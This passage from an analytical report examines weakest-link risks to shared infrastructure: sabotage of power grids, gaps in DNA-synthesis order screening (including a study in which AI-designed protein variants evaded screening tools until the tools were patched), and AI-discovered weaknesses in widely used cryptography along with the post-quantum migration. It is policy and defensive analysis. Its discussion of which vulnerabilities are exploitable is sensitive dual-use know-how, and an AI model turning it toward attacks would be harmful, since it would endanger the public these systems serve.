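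American rules have also changed since the study. Since 2015, the owners of the largest substations have had to identify the critical ones, have an outsider check the list, and plan how to protect those sites. In 2018, the Congressional Research Service's *NERC Standards for Bulk Power Physical Security* concluded that the grid was probably more secure than five years earlier, but not necessarily as secure as it needed to be. By then, auditors had checked about 45% of the companies with critical sites and found no major failures. But complying with a rule provides only limited reassurance, as Berlin's cable bridge showed.

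The attacks that people have actually carried out did much less harm than the FERC study describes.

| Attack | Who was affected | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Metcalf, April 2013 | no local blackout | – |
| Utah substation, September 2016 | 13,000 customers | up to 8 hours |
| German railways, October 2022 | thousands of travellers | about 3 hours |
| Two substations in North Carolina, December 2022 | up to 40,000 customers | up to 4 days by first estimates |
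| Berlin, September 2025 | about 50,000 customers | up to 35 hours |
| Berlin, January 2026 | 47,600 households and businesses | over 4 days |
| Italian railways, February 2026 | about 40,000 passengers | no comparable figure |

Each of these attacks affected only a town, a district or a region, but they were still serious. One woman died in the North Carolina outage. The Italian attack consisted of three incidents within four hours on the first full day of the Winter Olympics, and an anarchist group claimed it.

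It is less clear whether such attacks are becoming more common. OSW, a Polish research institute, writes that attacks on German infrastructure are increasingly frequent, but German police recorded no steady rise in politically motivated offences against energy facilities, with 121 in 2022, 173 in 2023, 151 in 2024 and a provisional 146 in 2025. These figures count a minor offence the same as a four-day blackout, so they could hide an increase in serious attacks.

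### Spare transformers and repair times

The length of an outage depends largely on what the attackers destroy. Berlin's grid company could build a temporary replacement for its cables in four days. At Metcalf, the damage averaged less than $900,000 per transformer, and the owner had the substation working again within about a month. If the transformers had been beyond repair, the owner would have had to order new ones.

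New transformers have become much harder to get. The average wait rose from about 50 weeks in 2021 to 120 weeks in 2024, according to *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024) by NIAC, a council that advises the US government on infrastructure. EEPower's *Transformer Supply Chain Woes Persist as Energy Demand Grows* gives a figure of 128 weeks for the second quarter of 2025. The wait for the highest-capacity units can now be four years, according to ESS News' *US transformer market faces severe supply constraints* (2026). One reason is that data centre operators are competing with power companies for transformers from the same factories. Many of those data centres are for AI, so the AI boom is making grids slower to repair, whatever the cause of the damage.

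Power companies need more spare transformers when replacements take longer to arrive. Suppose a group of power companies owns 100 large transformers, loses one in an average year, and orders a replacement each time. To have enough spares at least 95% of the time, the group needs three if replacements take 50 weeks and five if they take 120.

That calculation wrongly assumes that any spare can replace any transformer. *Innovation for the Transformer Supply Chain* (Pereira, 2026) gives an average of about 1.3 large transformers per design. At that rate, the group's 100 transformers would have about 77 designs, and five spares would match only a few of them. The largest units also weigh about 400 tons, so even a spare that fits may be hard to move to the site. The problem is concentrated in high-voltage units, which are less than 3% of American transformers but carry 60–70% of the electricity,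 according to the Congressional Research Service's *Physical Security of the U.S. Power Grid*.

### Drones and the cost of guarding everything

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked several Russian airbases with 117 small drones that it had smuggled into Russia. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that about 20 were hit and about 10 destroyed. Even by the American estimate, the loss was large, because some of the aircraft were bombers that Russia no longer makes.

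If each drone cost $1,000, all 117 cost $117,000, a tiny fraction of the price of one bomber. The operation also took about 18 months to prepare. If 50 people worked on it for that long at $50,000 a year each, their labour cost $3.75 million, more than thirty times as much as the drones. The total is still less than the price of one bomber, but few groups other than states could assemble such a team and keep it secret.

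AI had a supporting role. Human pilots flew the drones remotely, and the security service said software could take over guidance if a drone lost its signal. This would make it less effective to jam a drone's radio link, which is one of the main ways to stop it. Better guidance could also reduce the number of pilots. If one person could supervise ten drones, 117 drones would need 12 pilots instead of 117. But the pilots can sit in another country, and AI does not yet replace the people who have to bring the drones within range.

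A state at war can avoid that difficulty by launching larger drones and missiles from its own territory, as Russia continued to do against Ukraine's power system in 2026. Countries at peace have only begun to prepare for drones. In March 2026, the German government was still examining how to detect drones and defend energy sites against them, and it gave no date for a decision.

Guarding every site is unrealistic. Keeping one guard on duty around the clock takes about five people, so America's 55,000 substations would need 275,000 guards. At $60,000 a year each, they would cost $300,000 per site, or $16.5 billion a year in total. A lone guard could do little against a group of armed attackers or a drone. Fences can also fail, as they did at the Berlin cable bridge, where the arsonists got past a high fence with a barrier against climbing.

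Guarding only the most important sites is much cheaper. The Wall Street Journal reported that about 30 American substations were considered critical. One guard at each would cost $9 million a year, and ten at each would cost $90 million. Attackers might then choose less important sites, as they did in Utah and North Carolina, but the harm would usually be smaller and repairs easier. For the thousands of other sites, money is probably better spent on quick repair than on guards.

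### Which attacks can be copied

The people who attacked the Polish farms had automated at least part of their work, and they damaged equipment at 30 sites in one day. Once they had a working program and a password that many sites shared, attacking another farm took almost no extra effort. Setting fire to 30 cable bridges on the same day would take about 30 teams, each with its own transport and materials. It would also be much harder to keep secret. If each participant has an independent 5% chance of giving the plan away, the risk of exposure is about 10% with two people and 95% with 60.

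Repairs are much harder to copy than remote attacks because they can require people and materials on site. In Poland, the attackers changed the settings of some devices so that their owners could not reach them over the network, and a damaged controller may need a visit from a technician. If a crew can restore one farm a day, ten crews can restore 30 farms in three days, but 3,000 farms would take them 300 days.

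The low-effort, automated part of the Polish attack did not stop any generation. The only attack that stopped machinery followed 11 days of study at a single plant, and even there the attackers could not connect to some of the equipment. Their automation at the farms was also crude. When it failed on one device, it did not try the rest in that part of the network. Attackers can easily copy a program that disables a common device, but to disrupt a particular plant's process they need to know that plant.

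AI agents could make this study much faster. A team that needs 11 days per plant can prepare for about 33 plants a year, while 33 agents, each as skilled as the team, could prepare for the same number in 11 days. AISI has seen a model complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system. But a simulation may not represent a real plant's physical equipment well, and nobody has publicly documented an AI agent disrupting a real plant by itself.

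AI has helped less with physical attacks. It can guide a drone for part of its flight and could help attackers assemble scattered public information about a grid, which is another reason for the German government's current review of what grid companies must publish. None of the sabotage in the table is known to have depended on AI. Somebody still has to obtain the materials, travel to the site or bring a drone within range, and risk arrest. So far, AI has probably widened the gap between remote and physical attacks, because it makes remote attacks easier to copy and adapt, while physical ones still need nearly as many people as before.

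This is a problem for grids, because the n−1 rule relies on several elements seldom failing together. For most of the history of electricity, an attacker had to send people to each element to make that happen, but one who can reach many controllers through a shared password or flaw no longer has to. Poland's grid had enough spare capacity to lose 30 farms, but the investigators' assurance about those 30 does not show that it could lose 300.

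## DNA synthesis companies: one supplier that does not screen

An attack with an engineered disease takes people and materials. A computer file that describes a virus cannot infect anybody until someone turns it into physical genetic material. Many laboratories send the sequence they want to a company, which builds the DNA and posts it to them. This service, *DNA synthesis*, supports work on vaccines, diagnostic tests and gene therapy. It has also become very cheap. Researchers spent $300,000 on making one viral genome in 2002, and the materials would now cost less than $1,000, according to IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), written by staff at Sentinel Bio, which funds efforts to prevent the misuse of biology.

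Many DNA synthesis companies *screen* their orders. Software compares each sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, the company checks whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want that sequence, as many researchers do. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, have committed to both steps. Adoption across the industry is still limited, and cost is a major reason, according to *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening*.

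### When a refused customer can try elsewhere

About 200 companies worldwide sell gene-length DNA. If 199 of them refuse a dangerous order and one fills it, the customer still gets the DNA, so this is close to a pure weakest-link structure. A firm that neglects its own computer security may suffer the break-in itself, but a DNA company that doesn't screen orders saves money and leaves the risk to everyone else, so it has little reason to start.

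IFP thinks the weakest-link view is wrong here, because a company that refuses an order may also report it to the police. The customer can still try another company, but fear of being reported may stop some people from ordering at all. How much this helps depends on whether customers can tell which companies screen.

Suppose screening catches 90% of dangerous orders at the companies that do it, and a customer picks companies at random. If refusals have no consequences, the customer keeps trying and eventually succeeds. Now suppose half of all refusals stop the customer for good, because they are arrested or lose their nerve. The customer then succeeds 90% of the time if a fifth of companies screen, 71% if half do, 44% if four-fifths do, and 18% if all do. But a customer who knows which companies don't screen succeeds every time, as long as at least one such company remains.

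IFP describes a more detailed model with a similar pattern. Raising the share of companies that screen from 10% to 20% achieves almost nothing, but the benefit grows quickly after 50–60%. IFP's target is over 80%. The results depend on guesses about how attackers would react to a refusal, which can't be checked against past cases because nobody is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a weapon.

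IFP's main evidence for deterrence comes from car theft. American cities that introduced LoJack, a hidden transmitter that lets police track a stolen car, saw thefts fall sharply although fewer than 2% of cars had one. This comparison overstates how much DNA screening would deter attackers. If 2% of cars carry a transmitter, a professional thief who steals 100 cars has an 87% chance of taking at least one that does. Someone planning a biological attack may need to get past the checks only once or a few times, so low coverage would deter them much less.

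### Test orders from MIT

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tested the industry's checks in October 2023 by ordering a dangerous virus's DNA from 38 companies, with the FBI's approval. Of these, 36 shipped it. Kevin Esvelt (2024), who led the team, told a US Senate committee that the companies' actions were "perfectly legal", because no laws regulated DNA synthesis. Each company could decide what to check.

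Experts have argued over the methods of published tests like this one. IFP writes that several unpublished studies, some of which its authors helped run or reviewed, also found the industry's screening inadequate. The organisers keep those results secret to avoid revealing specific weaknesses. This is sensible, but outsiders have to take the conclusion on trust. The MIT result is also three years old. A 2024 American framework led more companies to screen, although later tests found that some that claimed to screen did it badly.

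### AI-designed proteins and the screening software

Even a company that screens every order depends on its software to detect threats. Screening programs have mostly looked for similarity to known sequences, but AI can now design proteins that no database contains. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested whether four screening tools would flag AI-generated variants of known dangerous proteins. They generated more than 75,000 variants with freely available AI programs, according to heise online's *Study*.

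Jacob Beal's team at RTX BBN Technologies makes one of the tools that screen DNA orders. When Beal gave it 10,000 AI-designed versions of one toxin, it caught almost none of them, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper. After the makers of this and other screening tools updated their software, the tools together flagged about 97% of the variants judged most likely to work, according to Particle.news' *AI-Designed Sequences Expose Screening Weaknesses as Stanford Validates Bacteriophage Genomes*.

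The danger from the 3% that screening missed depends on whether those variants would do any harm and whether anybody notices repeated attempts. The study measured neither. The researchers made none of the proteins, and IFP reports that later laboratory work on a few harmless proteins, altered in a similar way, found that they did not reliably keep their function. If each of 100 orders had an independent 3% chance of getting through, there would be a 95% chance that at least one did, but about 97 would be refused. Those refusals are evidence of repeated attempts, and it goes unused if the company only cancels suspicious orders.

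*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) reports on a later, harder test. Two of the four updated tools performed robustly without further changes, and the other two improved after upgrades. Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, still considers it urgent to develop other screening methods because AI design keeps advancing. One approach is to predict what a protein would do instead of checking what it resembles. AI models help with this too, so defenders benefit from some of the same progress.

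### How the update reached the suppliers

The researchers treated their finding like a software vulnerability. They told industry groups in confidence, worked with toolmakers on a fix, and published in October 2025 after what Microsoft calls a two-year effort. Some toolmakers patched their programs and others rebuilt them.

This was easier than fixing Log4Shell, the flaw in Log4j. Many owners did not know they had Log4j, but a DNA company knows that it uses screening software and who supplies it. Also, only a couple of hundred companies sell gene-length DNA, and several can share one tool, so a single repair can improve the checks at every company that uses it. But one blind spot in a shared tool weakens every company that relies on it, which is called a common-mode failure.

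A patch, however, helps only companies that have the software. Someone who runs an old version of Log4j can still install the fix, but a company that does not screen has nothing to update, so even perfect detection of AI-designed proteins would not make it safer. IFP therefore argues that getting more companies to screen is more urgent than improving detection, since attackers don't need AI to get a dangerous order past a company that doesn't screen. This is convincing for now, although the chance that a dangerous order is refused depends on both. If 80% of companies screen and their tools catch half of dangerous orders, a randomly chosen company refuses such an order only 40% of the time.

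### The rules in late 2026

Screening costs money, so companies that do it can lose business to those that don't. IFP cites a study in which a human reviewer's check of one customer cost $14.04, while an AI-assisted check cost $1.18 and was at least as accurate. A gene-length order typically costs $70 to $210, so the human check would add 7–20% to the cost of a new customer's first order, and the AI-assisted check less than 2%. The lower cost makes screening much easier to afford, but a company that sees no benefit in it still has a financial reason to skip it.

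The United States tightened its rules on 5 November 2026. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from a non-profit group that works on nuclear and biological threats. To be certified, a supplier must:

- screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, has verified
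- verify its customers
- report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027. Its 2024 predecessor also tied federal money to screening, but let suppliers vouch for their own compliance. Under the new policy, NIST will test suppliers, and buyers who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

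Private buyers can still use suppliers that do not screen. These buyers carry out an estimated 25% of American research on human pathogens, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. A supplier that serves only private customers does not have to screen. The policy also depends on NIST getting enough money, and a later president can change it. Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend screening to the private market. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA companies signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). DNA companies that already pay for screening have a commercial reason to want their rivals to pay too, but here their interest coincides with the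 public's.

The European Union's proposed Biotech Act would go further than the American policy by covering every company that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU. Fines could reach 5% of a company's global annual revenue. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expected the EU to adopt the act in 2027. Since October 2024, British guidance has asked suppliers to verify the customer's identity for every order and to have customers update their details every 18 months, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. The guidance is voluntary, though the government has since named mandatory screening as a priority.

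National laws can cover only part of this market. By IFP's count, 25% of gene-length suppliers are in the United States and 11% in the EU. If all of these suppliers screened and nobody else did, coverage would be 36%, below the level at which IFP's model shows large benefits. China, with another 33%, has no national screening rules, although some of its largest suppliers belong to the consortium and say they screen. An international screening standard exists, but countries do not have to adopt it, as *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* points out.

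American buying power extends the rules abroad to some degree. IFP spoke to a German supplier that had adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that rules for the whole American market could reduce the risk from roughly half of the world's orders. But if a few large suppliers fill most orders, the rules could still miss most of the small suppliers, and a customer refused elsewhere needs only one of them.

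IFP advises against publishing the names of companies that screen, because this helps attackers work out which ones don't. But researchers with federal grants have to know which companies are certified. Attackers who saw the certified list would still face some uncertainty, because a company missing from it may screen anyway. The problem arises because the rule applies only to some buyers, and a law covering every supplier would largely avoid it.

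### Machines in the buyer's own laboratory

A *benchtop synthesiser* makes DNA in the buyer's laboratory, so no outside company sees the order. Few laboratories have one so far, and mail-order companies remain the main source of gene-length DNA, but the sequences these machines can make are getting longer. As they improve, the number of companies that screen will be a poorer measure of how well a society is protected, because each machine without screening could become another unscreened supplier.

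The new American policy requires synthesisers bought with federal research money to refuse any job that a verified screening program has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University objects that the policy covers only new machines (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange older ones but does not require this. Like old industrial controllers, the existing machines could stay in use for years after safer models go on sale. IFP argues that building checks into new machines now would be far easier than adding them to thousands of machines later, and says that no one works full-time on making the machines secure.

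### What an attacker would still need

An attacker who obtained the DNA would still need equipment, time and considerable laboratory skill, and beginners often can't tell why their work has failed. The best evidence on whether AI removes this barrier is a trial by the research group Active Site, which Sentinel Bio helped to fund. Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks of laboratory work and let a randomly chosen group use AI models from mid-2025. IFP reports that the models did not substantially help with the full set of tasks needed to make a virus.

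However, the group with AI did better on 16 of the 17 individual tasks. If AI made no difference and each task were an independent coin toss, a result at least that lopsided in AI's favour would occur about once in 7,300 trials. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because the same people did many of the tasks and so the tasks were not independent. It still suggests small gains that had not yet added up to success on the whole sequence. In AISI's network tests, success on the whole sequence rose quickly when each step became a little more reliable, although a model cannot retry a failed experiment in seconds as it can a failed login. The trial's models are now more than a year old, so its result is a poor guide to what novices could do with the best models of late 2026.

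## Replacing the cryptography that everything shares

DNA companies that use the same screening tool have the same blind spots. Banks, websites and software suppliers have this problem on a far larger scale, because nearly all of them rely on the same few methods of *cryptography*, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. In December 2026, two AI companies announced that they had found weaknesses in some of this cryptography while testing their models.

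### What encryption and signatures do

When a customer opens a banking app, the phone and the bank need a shared secret key to *encrypt* their messages, which means scrambling them so that only the other side can read them. They start without a shared key, and anyone along the route can read their first messages, so they use *key exchange* to agree on a key. Usually, each side picks a secret number, computes a second number from it, and sends only the second. Each then combines its own secret with the number it received, and both get the same key. To work out the key, an eavesdropper who saw both transmitted numbers would have to solve a mathematical problem that should take longer than the age of the universe.

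The phone also has to check that it has reached the bank and not an impostor. The bank proves its identity with a *digital signature*, made with a secret key, as developers do when they sign software updates. A *certificate*, signed by a company that the phone's maker trusts, shows which key is the bank's. Signatures also protect many of the logins that staff use to manage servers.

Most key exchanges and signatures have relied on RSA or *elliptic curves*. RSA depends on the difficulty of splitting a huge number into its prime factors, while elliptic curves depend on a different problem and need shorter keys. Cryptography also protects chats, Wi-Fi networks, cars and electricity grids (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). Somebody who could solve the underlying problem with a feasible amount of computing could read the customer's payments,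 pose as the bank, or sign a malicious update in a software maker's name. The SolarWinds attackers had to break into the supplier to get a genuine signature on their code. With a practical attack on the algorithm, they could have forged the signature from outside, though they would still have needed a way to deliver the file.

### How one flaw exposes every user

Suppose 1,000 banks each have an independent 1% chance a year that an intruder reads their customers' traffic. On average, ten banks a year are compromised. Now suppose the only risk is that somebody finds a practical attack on the algorithm they all use, again with a 1% chance a year. The average is still ten banks a year, but it now comes from a common-mode failure that exposes all 1,000 banks together in one year out of a hundred.

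A careful bank can reduce the first risk but can do almost nothing about the second. Better staff and stronger passwords don't make the mathematical problem harder, and a second layer of encryption adds nothing if it uses the same algorithm. Recovery is also harder when everyone needs it at once. The usual fix is a software update, but if the flaw affects signatures, customers can no longer be sure who made the update.

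A second, unrelated algorithm helps, as any independent layer of defense does. A *hybrid* key exchange combines an old method with a new one, so an attacker has to break both.

Giving every bank its own algorithm would be a mistake. The two ends of a connection must use the same one, and few experts would bother to test an algorithm that only one bank used. As Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI wrote in their joint statement, "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". A shared algorithm is therefore less likely to have a hidden flaw, but any flaw would do more harm because it would affect everyone who uses the algorithm.

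### The findings of December 2026

On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American classified networks and also breaks foreign codes, urged operators of those networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to *post-quantum cryptography*. These newer algorithms use different mathematics and are designed to withstand quantum computers, which could break RSA and elliptic curves if anyone built one large enough. In a joint statement, the NSA and two other US agencies said that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use", but that they saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to it.

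Anthropic and OpenAI published their joint statement three days later. Their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed and software patches can't remove them. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They say the findings are not an immediate threat to the public and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

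*UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, confirmed to journalists that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use. He saw no immediate threat and didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery. The NCSC learned of it from the United States through classified channels, so Britain was assessing the same disclosure, not reporting a separate discovery.

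Claims about which algorithms are affected still rest on leaks and inference. The Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that the research did not break RSA-2048, a version of RSA used in online finance (Bloomingbit, *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048*, 2026). Suspicion has fallen mainly on elliptic curves with 256-bit keys. Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him that one of these curves, P-256, was broken (Soghoian, *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, 2026).

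Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, reached a similar conclusion from the NSA's guidance, which tells operators to look for elliptic curves other than two larger ones but does not list RSA. However, Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, points out that the agency's earlier guidance already specified the larger curves and long RSA keys, so the list would probably look much the same without any new attack. This greatly weakens Valsorda's inference. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes a post by Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and was briefed on the findings. Prince advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected, though he may have meant this as a cautious rule for planning rather than a description of the findings. The 256-bit curves are therefore only the leading guess.

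Even if the guess is right, "broken" can mean several things. The best publicly known attack on a 256-bit curve takes about 2^128 steps. A million machines that each did a trillion steps a second would need about ten trillion years to finish it. Cryptographers would call the curve broken if somebody found an attack that took 2^100 steps, but the same machines would still need 40,000 years. An attack of 2^64 steps would take them 18 seconds. Nobody outside a small group knows where on this scale the new attacks fall. The weaknesses could therefore be real even though security experts had seen no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, as Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*.

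Many people have confused these findings with four papers that Anthropic published on 30 November. One describes a slightly better way for a quantum computer to attack the new post-quantum standards. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the attack would still take more operations than there are atoms in the universe. The other three papers support the security of this kind of cryptography. NIST (2026) wrote on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards after assessing the research Anthropic had reported. Soghoian thinks NIST was referring only to the published papers. The assurance that the secret findings leave the new standards intact therefore comes mainly from the two companies, though the NSA's continued advice to adopt those standards supports it.

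### Replacing an algorithm step by step

An organisation first has to find out where it uses the old algorithm. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) lists network protocols, software libraries, cryptographic hardware, certificate systems and applications among the things that have to change. Much of this is inside products the organisation bought, just as Log4j was inside other products. If a company runs 2,000 programs and its search finds 95% of those that use the old algorithm, up to 100 will go on using it without anyone knowing.

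The next step is to update both ends of each connection. A bank that installs the new key exchange gains nothing when a customer's phone doesn't support it, because the two fall back on the old one. If 84% of phones and 84% of servers support the new key exchange, independently of each other, only about 70% of connections use it. Adoption can still be quick, because a few companies make most browsers and phones and a few run much of the web's infrastructure.

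Certificates take longer to replace because phone and browser makers have to trust new certificate issuers, the issuers have to sign new certificates, and every website has to install one. The new signatures are also much larger. The smallest version of ML-DSA, the main post-quantum signature standard, produces 2,420-byte signatures, compared with 64 bytes for P-256, and a web connection usually carries several. According to Valsorda, ML-DSA is "nowhere near as available" as the new key exchange.

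Some devices will never support the new algorithms, such as old industrial controllers that their makers no longer update. An owner can sometimes put such a device behind a newer one that handles its outside connections, or cut it off from other networks. According to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, the NSA's guidance also suggests using larger versions of the established algorithms as a stopgap, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys. If none of these options works, the owner has to replace the device.

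Devices that can be updated also have a deadline. A device that accepts only updates with an old-style signature must receive its new software before attackers can forge that signature and send the device their own updates.

### Old options and old recordings

A new signature algorithm does not protect anyone from forgery until devices stop accepting the old one. Suppose a bank replaces its certificate with a post-quantum one, but its customers' phones still accept both kinds. An attacker who can forge old signatures can make an old-style certificate in the bank's name, and the phones will accept it. If a phone trusts 150 certificate issuers and 149 of them have changed, the attacker can forge a certificate from the last one. Valsorda writes that authentication is secure only when no vulnerable issuer is left, which makes this a weakest-link problem in the strict sense.

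People delay disabling the old algorithm because doing so locks out users whose devices can't run the new one. If 2% of a bank's five million customers have phones that are too old, the bank would lock out 100,000 people. It would put this off because those customers would complain the next morning, while the attack may never happen.

Key exchange is different because each connection that uses the new method is safe from later decryption, even if other connections are not. But the new method cannot protect anything already sent, and the NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to read later. If a hospital sends a record in 2026 that must stay private for 20 years, and a practical attack arrives in 2034, anyone who stored the traffic can read the record 12 years too early. Switching to the new method in 2030 protects what the hospital sends afterwards, but the records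 it sent from 2026 to 2030 stay exposed. Recorded traffic is therefore a good reason to change key exchange first. Forged signatures become a danger only when the attack is practical, but the old signature methods must be gone by then.

### How long it took to retire SHA-1

SHA-1 is an algorithm for computing hashes, short codes that stand for longer texts. A signature normally covers a document's hash, so someone who can make two documents with the same hash can get a signature on one and attach it to the other. SHA-1 was in use throughout the web when three Chinese cryptographers, Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu, found a way to make such a pair about 2,000 times faster than by brute force. The attack still required too much computing power for anyone to carry it out at the time.

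| Event | Date | Years after the first break |
|---|---|---|
| Wang, Yin and Yu's theoretical attack | 2005 | 0 |
| NIST's deadline to stop making new SHA-1 signatures | end of 2013 | nearly 9 |
| Main browsers begin rejecting SHA-1 certificates | early 2017 | 12 |
| Researchers publish the first pair of files with the same hash | February 2017 | 12 |
| A stronger attack, good enough to impersonate people, for under $100,000 | 2020 | 15 |
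| NIST's deadline to remove SHA-1 from remaining federal uses | end of 2030 | nearly 26 |

The web stopped using SHA-1 certificates at almost the same time that the attack became practical. Cryptographers broke an older hash, MD5, in 2004, but one Microsoft licensing service was still issuing certificates with it years later. The makers of Flame, a spying program discovered in 2012, used this to forge a Microsoft signature and spread their program as a Windows update.

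SHA-1 was also an easier case. Its replacement had been a standard since 2002, took up little extra space and worked in much the same way. The post-quantum migration has to change both key exchange and signatures, on many more devices. SHA-1 finally disappeared from the web because a few browser makers decided to reject SHA-1 certificates, and websites that kept them lost their visitors.

### Adoption and deadlines

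The first half of the new migration is going well. About 70% of British internet traffic already uses post-quantum encryption, according to Whitehouse. A few large services dominate that traffic, so the figure is weak evidence about a hospital's internal systems or a factory's controllers. It also leaves out post-quantum signatures, which most website owners can only prepare for so far.

| Who must act | What they must do | Deadline |
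|---|---|---|
| Suppliers of US classified and military systems | meet the NSA's newer rules | 1 January 2027 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | move their own systems | first half of 2027 |
| British organisations | move their highest-priority systems | end of 2030 |
| US federal agencies | change key exchange in their most important systems | 2030 |
| US federal agencies | change signatures in those systems | 2031 |
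| Everyone who follows NIST's standards | stop using RSA and elliptic curves altogether | after 2035 |

The first date comes from *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026), and the last from *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (EconoTimes, 2026). NIST will also discourage the old algorithms at every key size after 2030 (*NIST IR 8547 Final*, Ivezic, 2026). These dates may soon change because NIST has promised a faster timetable, according to Soghoian, but Britain has not changed its own.

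If removing the old signatures takes as long as removing SHA-1 did, counting from the December findings, it will finish in about 2038, three years after NIST's final date. Phones and browsers will probably be faster because they update automatically. Equipment that runs for decades could easily take longer, and Hurst gives such equipment as a reason for the NSA's hurry.

The deadlines look late if other people can repeat the discovery. Open-weight models have recently been four to seven months behind the best closed ones on tests of computer attacks. A similar lag in mathematics would let others find the same weaknesses well before 2030. They may take longer because the models that made the discovery are unreleased, and even after finding a weakness, they may lack the computing power to use it. But every capable laboratory and intelligence agency now knows from the announcement that there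 is something to find. By withholding the details, the companies slow those rivals but also leave owners unsure which systems to change first.

Soghoian warns that a rushed migration will cost far more than a planned one and could take important systems down. With no immediate threat, most organisations have time to test each change before making it. But waiting until 2035 is probably too risky, and so is assuming that this replacement will be the last. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview had significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to be post-quantum. No production system was affected, but the result shows that new algorithms can fail too. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) therefore treats the ability to change algorithms as part of the migration. A company that can replace an algorithm by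 changing a setting could respond to the next discovery in days, provided that the systems it connects to can do the same.

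## Proposals to make the whole depend less on its weakest part

A company that can change its cryptography quickly depends less on any one algorithm. Proposals for software, networks and whole industries have a similar aim. Some better protect the weakest part, while others change the structure so that the rest can keep working if that part fails.

### Removing whole classes of flaw

In the programming languages C and C++, programmers manage the computer's memory by hand. A small mistake can let a program read or overwrite data outside the area set aside for it, and an attacker can use this to steal information or take control of the machine. Heartbleed was a flaw of this kind. Microsoft and Google have each traced about 70% of the serious vulnerabilities in major products to memory mistakes. *Memory-safe languages*, such as Rust, Go and Java, prevent most of these mistakes from doing harm,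 either by rejecting the faulty code or by stopping the program.

Google's Android phone system provides the best measured results. From about 2019, Google wrote more and more of Android's new code in memory-safe languages and left most of the old code alone. Memory flaws found per year fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, and from 76% to 24% of Android's vulnerabilities. The old code still became safer, because testers kept finding its flaws while programmers added fewer new ones.

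In 2025, Google estimated that its Rust code had about 0.2 memory flaws per million lines, compared with roughly 1,000 in its C and C++ code. Testers have had less time to find flaws in the Rust code, but that can hardly explain such a large gap. Google also found that Rust changes spent less time in review and that programmers had to withdraw them less often, so writing new code in a safe language need not take more work.

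Eliminating every memory-safety flaw would still leave the other 30% of flaws. If an attacker finds one usable flaw per 1,000 hours of searching, removing 70% of flaws raises the time to about 3,300 hours. An AI that searches three or four times faster would bring it back to about 1,000. Memory safety also would not have prevented Log4Shell, since Log4j was written in Java, a memory-safe language, or the XZ Utils backdoor, which somebody added on purpose.

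A *machine-checked proof* can rule out more kinds of flaw. Programmers write a specification, which states exactly what the program must and must not do. They then prove mathematically that the program meets it for every possible input, and a small checking program verifies each step. In 2009, Australian researchers completed such a proof for seL4, the core of an operating system. The proof covered about 8,700 lines of code, ran to about 200,000 lines, and took about 20 person-years. At that rate, a proof for the 41 million lines of the Linux kernel would take about 94,000 person-years.

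Designers therefore use proofs mainly for a small core that keeps the other parts of a system separate. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded a project that put seL4 on an unmanned helicopter. Professional testers who already controlled one part of its onboard computer could not break into the rest. A flaw in one of the unproved parts was still possible, but it no longer endangered the whole system.

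AI could greatly reduce the labour of writing proofs. A proof checker accepts only valid steps, so an AI gets the clear signal of success that Chismon found missing from most defensive work. People still have to get the specification right. If nobody specifies that a login page must reject blank passwords, a page that accepts them can pass every check.

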